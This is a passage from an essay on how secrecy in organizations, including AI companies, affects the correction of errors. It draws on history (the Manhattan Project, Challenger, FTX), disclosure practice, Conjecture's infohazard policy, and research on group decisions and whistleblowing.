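Joliot declined. Weart reports that he believed in open science and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the agreement. As far as the French knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and the French doubted that the manuscripts could be kept from Germany. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, that Joliot apparently also refused because the *Physical Review* had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. Publication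 continued for about another year.

This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one laboratory's decision was enough to defeat the plan. The French, like Fermi and Bohr, thought a bomb was many years away. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They had not considered separating large amounts of the rare isotope uranium-235, or using plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered.

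Physicists censored themselves fairly thoroughly from 1940. The editors of the *Physical Review* withheld papers for fear that German scientists would use them to build a bomb (APS News, 2024). Among other results, American physicists withheld the finding that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. In Germany, a measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe made carbon look unsuitable, and work on graphite reactors stopped. If the Americans had published their figure, the Germans might have noticed the mistake. Secrecy probably helped the Allies here by preventing the enemy from correcting an error, though the German project had many other troubles, so the error may not have been decisive.

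Szilard's plan would have done little damage to error correction on his own side, because a physicist in Paris or Copenhagen could still have read a Columbia manuscript and found any errors in it. The plan was a form of selective disclosure, in which people share information with those who can check it or act on it and withhold it from everyone else.

### Giving defenders time

Computer security researchers routinely use selective disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker in private, then publishes the details once the maker has repaired it or a deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, has long given makers 90 days to make repairs. Without a deadline, a maker who didn't want to pay for the repair could leave customers exposed for years. The secrecy ends by a known date, and the people who can correct the mistake hear of it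 first.

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had a harder problem of this kind. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", without saying which systems. The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to resist quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He had learned of it through classified channels and declined to name the algorithms, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

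In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the American government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They expected to finish moving their own systems to the new codes in the first half of 2027.

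These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the codes, whereas a maker can repair faulty software with an update. Britain's timetable for doing this gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing an attack before then could help criminals and hostile governments more than defenders, who can start replacing the codes without knowing how the attack works. The companies also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy can only give defenders more time, which they need to replace the codes.

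The vagueness also had drawbacks. The three American agencies jointly said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA called them a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, thought the cause might be a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a more efficient quantum attack, or progress in quantum error correction. He found no public information that made any of these more likely than the others (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*).

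People speculated about the undisclosed research. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes people online worrying that the codes protecting banks were days or weeks from failing. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an American official felt the need to tell Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people did not have to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

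That same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer codes, unrelated to the secret weaknesses. It had first shown the work to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers. After publication, any expert could examine the claim, and independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. With the secret weaknesses, by contrast, the public has to rely on the companies and on officials such as Whitehouse. Withholding the method still looks prudent, but it means far fewer people can notice if the companies or the agencies have misjudged the danger.

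### Stolen models and trade secrets

AI companies also withhold information to prevent theft. Bostrom uses the term enemy hazard for the risk that an adversary grows stronger by obtaining information. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the finished system without paying to train it, and could try to remove its safeguards.

Companies can protect model weights without interfering much with error correction. Staff can question a model, test it and read reports about its behaviour without being able to download it. Some research requires direct access to the weights, but a company can let people do that work on its own secure computers. The risk of theft is a good reason to restrict access to the weights, but a much weaker reason to forbid colleagues to discuss what the model did in a test.

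Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the risk that another firm obtains a company's trade secrets and weakens its position. The harm falls on the company, but leaders of AI safety companies may answer that the public also suffers if a less careful competitor takes the lead. That may be true, but only if their company is more careful than the competitor, and its staff need information to check whether it is. Bostrom also noted that the larger a lead in military technology, the faster the leader's secrets may leak. If AI is similar, secrecy about methods will give the leading company only a temporary advantage.

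### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, a start-up that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), published its internal rules on information hazards. The rules cover discoveries that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence and explicitly exclude "PR hazards" and damage to reputation.

The company justifies keeping secrets from its own staff with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. Even at 99% each, the chance is 74%.

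When a new project starts, its leader meets the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who is Connor Leahy, the chief executive. They consider what the project covers, what people have already written about it, who knows of it and who should. They then assign it to one of three tiers:

- Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, and the coordinator must be on the list.
- Members of a private project may share it with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or the staff of another safety organization.
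- Anyone may hear about a public project, though staff should still use discretion.

Anyone may ask for a project to start as a secret, and Leahy has to justify any refusal. New work that could conceivably advance AI capabilities should be secret by default. Members of a secret project may tell colleagues only that they work on one. Ideally, most staff would not know how many such projects exist.

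A member who wants to let someone new into a secret first asks the project leader, then tells the rest of the group. If anyone objects, Leahy decides. Even if everyone agrees, he can veto the newcomer, but he is supposed to do so only when he has private information against admitting them. All of a project's members and Leahy must consent before it moves from secret to private. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outside experts agree.

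Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including a senior leader, loses their job. Leahy judges whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about his decision with everyone who knows the secret. If he is the suspect, a named colleague judges the case, possibly with outside reviewers. The policy treats honest mistakes leniently and encourages people to report them quickly. The whole staff discusses the rules every quarter.

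Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing its policy. It wanted others to be able to hold it accountable, and it hoped that organizations with similar rules could share secrets more confidently. It also expected readers to suggest improvements, since its own reviewers had disagreed about parts of the text.

The policy's best feature for error correction is that Leahy sees every project, so he can notice when two secret teams each hold half of the same problem. But the policy then depends on his judgement, much as the Omladina depended on its first thumb. Making a project secret is also far easier than releasing it, so one member's mistaken fear can keep a harmless project from the public, as in the veto version of the unilateralist's curse.

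Under the policy, staff are also supposed to share secrets by word of mouth and keep them out of writing where possible. This reduces leaks, but if a project later goes wrong, there may be no written record of who knew of the problem and when.

### Technical content and information about decisions

The strongest arguments for secrecy concern technical content, meaning information that would help someone build or do something dangerous. Examples include an attack on a code and a faster method for training models. Organizations also hold information about decisions, such as the risks their leaders knew of, the incidents that occurred and the commitments they broke. If a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, the minutes of the meeting where its leaders decided this would not help anyone build a weapon, but a director who read them could stop it from happening again.

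Data hazards seldom justify hiding information about decisions, because an editor can usually remove the dangerous details from an incident report and leave the rest. Idea hazards sometimes justify secrecy, if the incident reveals an ability that rivals did not know AI systems could have. Attention hazards can be a good reason for delay. A report that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack is dangerous while the gap remains open, but much less so afterward. In the meantime, the people who must repair the gap, and those who can order the repair, still need to know about it.

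A template hazard is a weaker excuse for secrecy. News that one company broke its safety commitments could encourage others to break theirs, but this is more likely if the company faces no consequences, and hiding the news protects it from consequences. The risk of commercial harm can justify keeping a launch date or a budget from competitors, but keeping them from directors, who already owe the company confidentiality, is much harder to justify.

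Bostrom's list also includes an embarrassment hazard. He notes elsewhere that a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is, though his arrest may be good for everyone else. A leader who hides a broken promise avoids a real harm to herself, but that harm may be what makes her organization change course. Conjecture was therefore right to leave reputational damage out of its policy.

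Defenders of secrecy could reply that bad news can do harm even when it doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm. Cryptocurrency prices fell after the warnings of December 2026, which gives this argument some support. But much of the alarm came from how little the agencies and companies had said, and Bostrom's advice about partial information suggests that they should have said more, sooner, about what was not at risk.

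An attentive rival can infer what a secret is from the decision to keep it. In January 1939 a telegram reached Columbia saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and a secretary opened it by mistake. Szilard correctly concluded that the Paris group was working on fission, although Weart finds it unclear what the telegram was really about.

In a more troublesome example, Conjecture's policy treats it as hazardous to reveal that the company has used, or is even interested in using, a published technique for training networks faster. The danger is real, because the news could draw other developers' attention to the technique. But a safety company's choice to speed up its training is also the kind of decision that its supporters might want to challenge. Telling the whole staff and a few outside critics, but not the public, would allow some challenge with less risk of drawing that attention.

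The dates that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are a harder case still. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them how quickly the companies' models are improving, or roughly which model found the weaknesses. But an outsider would need the same dates to check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". A reviewer with clearance could compare the date of each discovery with the date of the report to the government and, without revealing either date, tell the public how long the companies had waited.

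## Experiments and surveys on sharing information and speaking up

Psychologists and management researchers have studied how well ordinary groups share what they know and how often employees keep quiet. In most of these studies, people were free to speak. The failures the researchers found are therefore probably a baseline, and any harm from a secretive organization's rules would add to it.

### Hidden profiles

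A group can choose badly when each member knows only some of the facts and the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining what each of them alone knows.

Suppose three managers at an AI company are deciding whether to delay the release of a model. There are seven reasons to delay and four to release, all equally good. All three managers know the four reasons to release and one of the reasons to delay. Each also knows two reasons to delay that the others don't. Each manager therefore counts four reasons to release against three to delay, and wants to release. If they told each other everything, they would count seven reasons to delay against four to release.

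In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether group members tell each other everything they know. They gave 228 American students descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. The students read the descriptions alone and then met in groups of four to pick the best candidate.

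In 18 of the groups, every member had read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member had read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the four members together had every fact and the researchers had warned them that their descriptions might differ.

Discussion did not help. In one version, which made candidate B look best to each reader, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. When the facts were split among group members, students left the discussion remembering more of the winner's good points but not noticeably more of his faults, although other members could have told them of several. All seven of the groups with split facts that chose A had at least two members who liked him from the start.

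Stasser and Titus explain this partly by people's habit of arguing for what they already prefer and partly by probability. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), while a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance. This is the same formula used earlier for the chance of fifty colleagues catching a flaw. It implies that a problem only one person knows about can easily go unmentioned, even in a friendly meeting.

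Later experiments mostly agree. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). Students did badly even when they had a financial reason to take care. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes offered money for good decisions, and their groups still did worse than they would have by guessing.

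*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992) reports that groups of students working on a murder mystery overlooked less information when they believed they had enough evidence to solve it. Sharika and colleagues likewise told their participants that one of three job candidates was the right answer, and 23 of 44 groups found that candidate. Groups seem to keep looking for evidence when they think they are solving a problem, but may stop once most members agree if they think they are giving an opinion.

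Appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose task is to argue against the favoured option, also improved decisions in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, but it caused more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading. George Ball, who had a similar role in the Johnson administration, had little success with it.

A compartmentalized organization might keep its teams apart for months and then hold one open meeting to decide whether a model is safe to release. Even if everyone at the meeting could speak freely, the organization would have recreated the version of the task that most groups fail. In the 1985 experiment, groups did much better when every member had all the facts beforehand than when members started with different facts and then talked.

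However, the eightfold difference applies only when the shared facts are misleading, as the experimenters made them. In many real decisions, the facts that everyone knows favor the right choice, and a group loses little by neglecting the rest. The students also had to rely on memory in a single short discussion, whereas staff at an AI company can circulate a document, check a log and resume the discussion the following week.

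### Feeling safe enough to speak

The management scholar Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected units with better leadership to make fewer errors, but these units had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson suspected that their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and judged how open each was. The more open units tended to have higher recorded error rates.

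Edmondson's sample of eight units is very small, and she could not observe errors that nobody reported. But the finding suggests that comparing AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose could be misleading, because a company may have few recorded incidents either because its staff are careful or because they do not write incidents down.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Teams with higher psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as discussing errors and asking for feedback, and people outside the teams rated their performance higher.

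A survey like this cannot rule out that success came first and made people feel safe. Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples in a meta-analysis and again found that people who felt safer shared more information and learned more. Most of those samples also came from surveys, so combining them does little to show what causes what.

People also may not know how well their own group is doing. Sharika and colleagues recorded participants' heart rates and, after the discussion, had them fill in Edmondson's questionnaire and others about teamwork. How closely members' heart rates moved together predicted with more than 70% accuracy whether a group had found the right candidate. The members' own ratings were less accurate predictors. The participants had just met, so colleagues of several years may judge each other better.

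Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) studied why people keep quiet at work. They interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% could recall a time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer, which would damage relationships they valued. Many also thought speaking up would make no difference.

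Speaking up and holding back are partly separate, since an employee may raise five concerns in a month and still hold back a sixth about her director's favourite project. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that psychological safety was more closely related to how much people held back, while their belief that they could have an effect was more closely related to how much they spoke up. A company that promises never to punish dissent may therefore hear fewer concerns than it expects if staff have never seen a concern change a decision. Secrecy could easily weaken employees' belief that they can have an effect, because people who raise a concern about a restricted project may never learn what happened as a result.

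Leaders can badly overestimate how safe their staff feel speaking up. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. Three in ten employees said they did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical behaviour by AI tools, for fear of retaliation, while 90% of executives thought their staff were comfortable doing so. These companies use AI rather than develop it, and Writer has an interest in the subject. Still, an executive who hears little dissent cannot easily tell whether staff agree or are keeping quiet.

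### When privacy helps

Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) is the best-known experimental evidence that openness can lead people to hide information. Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China whose open floor let managers see everyone. Researchers who took jobs on the production lines found that workers had invented faster methods and hid them whenever managers were watching. The workers thought it was easier to follow the official procedure than to explain why they had departed from it.

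Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines and compared their output with that of the others. Output on the curtained lines rose by about 10 to 15% over the following months. Workers behind the curtains could try a change, drop it if it failed and show it to the person beside them. Only a few lines had curtains, and assembling phones is repetitive work with easily counted output, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. But this was a field experiment, unlike most research on psychological safety.

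The curtains gave a team privacy, but workers inside them could see and discuss everything their line did, and managers still received the phones and could test them. Compartmentalization would instead put a curtain between each worker and the next, and let the manager see over every curtain. Bernstein's result doesn't support that arrangement, which would have stopped workers from teaching each other the faster methods.

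His result supports Nate Soares's hope that MIRI's researchers would talk more freely in private. It also supports letting a safety team discuss half-formed doubts without a director in the room. But a team with that privacy might hide its failures as well as its experiments. In the factory, a badly assembled phone would eventually fail a test. A safety team may have no comparable test of its work, so someone outside the team needs to see its conclusions and the evidence for them.

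### What whistleblowers did

Whistleblower cases can show what speaking up involves but not how common it is, because they leave out people who stayed silent. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and include Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Chelsea Manning, who gave American military files to WikiLeaks.

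Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to answer dozens of questions about each case. They gave a range where they could not settle a point for every case. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to gain money from their lawsuits.

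Half of the 30 people made their first report inside the organization. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to someone outside. The even split in first reports is a little surprising, because Transformer had found that almost all insiders try an official channel first, and about three-quarters of those who have received awards from the American financial regulator did so. The difference probably arises because people who go straight to the press are more likely to become famous, and so to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

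At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. The wrongdoing had often begun before the whistleblower found out about it, so the difference between the two figures is not the delay in correcting the problem.

Employers or others retaliated against between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Careers suffered in about half the cases, although at least 17% of the whistleblowers ended up better off. Before reporting, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act.

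The sample contains only people whose disclosures succeeded, so it cannot show whether fear or doubt stops most of those who stay silent. It may also overstate how often whistleblowers face retaliation, because a dramatic dismissal is more likely to become famous than a case where a manager listens and fixes the problem. But an employee deciding whether to speak has probably heard of the same famous cases and may reasonably expect the same treatment. The sample could therefore reflect potential whistleblowers' beliefs fairly well, even if it misrepresents whistleblowing in general.

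The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has published a similar collection of cases from AI and technology companies. In four of its six named cases, people raised the matter internally first. One of the four, Shane Jones, complained that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, and he still works at Microsoft. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety problems at Tesla and won two legal cases, but AIWI says he remains unemployed.

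The collection also has 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders of AI companies spoke anonymously to journalists. AIWI's finding that every named case had some effect on a company is not very informative, because AIWI selected its cases from more than 70, did not contact the companies, and counts public scrutiny as an effect. The move towards anonymity is more interesting, because an anonymous source cannot easily help correct the problem when colleagues who read the article cannot ask her, for example, which test she meant.

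### Surveys of people who work on AI

In a Movchan Agency poll reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% said they feared losing equity.

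The headline called these safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so a worker who kept quiet about an inflated sales claim would count the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. The figure also covers AI workers in general, not just the staff of companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It is close to the 85% that Milliken and her colleagues found among ordinary employees in 2003. The two studies asked different questions in different ways, but the poll is poor evidence that people in AI are unusually silent. The AI workers' reasons are more distinctive, since few people in the industries Milliken studied would have had so much money tied up in their employer's shares.

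In a better survey now under way, AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions about what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. AIWI has promised a report. To keep out impostors, the survey includes questions that only an employee of such a company should be able to answer. People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, though. AIWI also does not intend to compare companies, so the results could show how common silence is but not whether it is more common at the more secretive companies.

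Surveys like this are hard to run. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter after it asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Employees may also doubt promises of anonymity. According to AIWI's case summaries, OpenAI's security team used a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and email to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

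Other research is related to the question but doesn't answer it. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research which concluded that workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognize. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed the companies themselves for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which can show whether a company has a policy but not whether its staff would dare to use it.

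### Small, highly selected organizations

MIRI and the safety teams of AI companies differ in several ways from the groups in these studies. One difference is that their members know each other well, which may help them combine what they know. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's experiment, *Group composition and decision making*, groups that included people who already knew each other were the most likely to identify the culprit in a mystery when each member had different clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. A close-knit safety team may therefore be fairly good at combining facts that different members hold, but less good at questioning a conclusion they all drew from the same facts.

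Intelligence and training probably do not protect a group from hidden profiles, because a fact that only one member knows has fewer chances to come up than a fact that everyone knows. Expertise should help most when members can check the answer to a question, such as whether a monitoring tool has a bug. Whether a plan will keep a future system under control is much more a matter of judgement, and groups seem more likely to stop looking for information too early when they are making judgements.

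Research on psychological safety applies less directly to AI safety organizations. The teams Edmondson studied worried about admitting mistakes and asking for help. Researchers at a mission-driven organization might do both easily and still hesitate to say that its main strategy is wrong. A high average score on her questionnaire would not reveal this hesitation.

The whistleblower cases resemble a small nonprofit even less. The typical organization in Beri and Baker's sample had tens of thousands of employees, and 29 of the 30 were businesses or parts of governments. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations, where an insider can often point to a rule that someone broke. A researcher who thinks her company is taking too great a risk with a new model may have no such rule to point to, and her colleagues may disagree with her in good faith. Beri and Baker expect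 reporting to be especially harmful to whistleblowers in AI, because careers there are lucrative and people in the field know each other.

None of these researchers varied how much leaders kept from their staff and then measured how quickly the organization corrected a mistake. An AI company could use its own records to compare projects that differ in how many people have clearance, measuring how long each took to fix a problem after someone first wrote it down. The company would need to compare problems of similar difficulty. It would also need to consider that, as with the hospital units, the projects with the fewest recorded problems might be the ones where people had stopped reporting them.

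## Secrecy and correction in four historical cases

The American army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, came close to the missing experiment on secrecy. Scientists at one laboratory talked fairly freely with each other, while most people at the project's factories did not know what they were making.

### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope, from the much more common uranium-238. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge in 1943, had to call uranium "Tuballoy" or risk imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

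The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalled that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that those under them knew nothing. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the amount of uranium-235 in a sample, but Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, asked to go and look. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted.

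At the plant he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, which was uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

The Army had worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much at once. It had not realized that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. In water, a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction, which could kill everyone nearby with radiation, though it would not destroy a city. In Feynman's telling, the officers concluded that Segrè's visit had been the mistake: "We shouldn't have let any information get to them!"

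Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium Oak Ridge could safely keep together, and sent Feynman to deliver the results. Feynman found conditions at the plant worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall.

Before Feynman met the plant's engineers, a lieutenant told him that the colonel in charge had ordered him to give them safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey such rules unless they understood them. He added, in words Oppenheimer had supplied, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave way. The engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign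 the plants.

Feynman enjoyed telling stories about himself, and a friend quoted in Wellerstein's *Feynman and the Bomb* (2014) said that he "surrounded himself with a cloud of myth". Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, also read the Oak Ridge story as one about ignorance caused by secrecy, and compared it with a study of Feynman's technical reports. The reports are much more sober than the story, but they confirm the danger. Oak Ridge could safely store any amount of ordinary uranium, but 350 grams of uranium enriched to 50% was dangerous in water unless the staff added cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. That is less than a fiftieth of the roughly 20 kilograms that Feynman remembered as the Army's figure for a bomb. The hazard and the correction are therefore well documented, but Feynman is the only source for the conversation with the colonel.

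Secrecy seems to have been the main cause here. The physics that Oak Ridge lacked was already public, since scientists had published the effect of slow neutrons on uranium before Szilard's campaign for silence took hold. But few people at the plant had any reason to connect it with their work. The secrecy also nearly prevented the correction, because Segrè found the danger only by chance, while visiting for another reason.

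Explaining the danger does not remove it, though. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) discusses the first four accidental chain reactions in the world. All of them happened at Los Alamos, among people who understood neutrons very well, and two of them each killed a physicist. Oak Ridge had an accident in June 1958, fourteen years after Feynman's lecture, when a solution containing about 2.5 kilograms of enriched uranium flowed by mistake into a 55-gallon drum (Callihan and Thomas, 1959, *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant*).

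Feynman saw a second effect of secrecy at Los Alamos itself. The Army had sent young soldiers there to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they solved nine in the next three months. Some of that improvement must have had other causes, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the team had learned to run several problems at once.

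How the soldiers handled errors is more revealing than their speed. At first, when they found a mistake in a calculation, they repeated the work. Later they noticed that a wrong number initially affected only the cards near it, then spread a little further in each cycle. So they recalculated about ten cards around the mistake while the full deck of fifty kept running, then put the corrected cards in. People who had no idea what they were calculating would have been unlikely to think of this.

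### The O-rings on *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

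A presidential commission blamed NASA managers for the disaster. It concluded that they had broken rules to keep to the launch schedule and had not told their superiors about the engineers' objections. If that account is complete, the disaster is a clear case of managers hiding bad news.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) explains how she chose *Challenger* as an example of misconduct but came to think that it wasn't one. More than a year into her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that NASA's rules permitted all of them. For example, after serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before every flight. The commissioners thought he had ignored the constraint. But at NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed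 document showing that the review had taken place.

Vaughan reconstructed almost a decade of decisions about the boosters and found the same sequence repeated. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each successful flight became a reason to accept similar damage, or slightly more, the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers did it together. Even Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had until then agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

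Everyone involved knew about the damage, but the organization's structure hid how serious it was, which is an example of structural secrecy. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review that was meant to be adversarial and was open to all. At the lowest level, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts. At the top level, the presentation on the boosters was two pages long and took ten minutes, and it left out the doubts and contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

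The damage was also easy to explain away, because it would appear on one flight, the engineers would fix something, and several clean flights would follow. Other problems seemed more pressing. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes, because NASA lost an expensive booster if they failed, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

Vaughan's account strongly challenges the idea that concealment by leaders is the main obstacle to error correction. The shuttle flew for years with a known O-ring fault, and that record would have looked much the same if every NASA manager had been candid. Concealment may help explain why *Challenger* flew in January 1986, since senior officials might well have postponed the launch if they had heard the night before that the contractor's own engineers opposed it.

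Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's explanation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her after reading the draft. He had objected and particular people had overruled him, and an explanation based on culture and structure can make that seem less important than it was. NASA engineers wrote to Vaughan to say she had got it right, but they had some reason to prefer a story about an honest mistake.

The same explanation was given for the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. NASA had come to accept foam striking the wing, much as it had accepted O-ring damage, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, structural secrecy made this worse. *Columbia* does not independently confirm the explanation, because Vaughan interpreted both cases and largely wrote the relevant chapter of the accident board's report.

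NASA did not look at the whole O-ring record until Challenger had exploded and a commission could demand every document. Even then, neither NASA nor Thiokol ever brought together everyone who had been on the call on the eve of the launch to compare accounts. The participants had sat in three different places, and until they read Vaughan's draft, they knew only what people had said on the line and in their own room. An AI company could open every safety meeting to all its staff and still have this problem if the people who approve a model see only a short summary of the argument.

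### FTX and its early doubters

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and Alameda Research, a firm that traded on it. He was the most famous supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he said he was making money to give it away. Several early employees of Alameda came from the movement. Some of them fell out with him and left in 2018, before FTX existed.

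FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. At the trial, Gary Wang, FTX's technology chief, testified that he had changed the exchange's code on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda could withdraw more money than it had. The extra money belonged to FTX's customers. Most of the staff did not know about this arrangement. Wang and two other members of the inner circle, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty.

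Adam Yedidia, a developer and an old friend of Bankman-Fried, testified that in mid-2022 he learned that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion and asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried admitted that the company was less secure than it had been, but said he expected to fix the problem in time. Yedidia trusted him and kept working. He had noticed a serious problem, but raised it with the person least likely to act on it.

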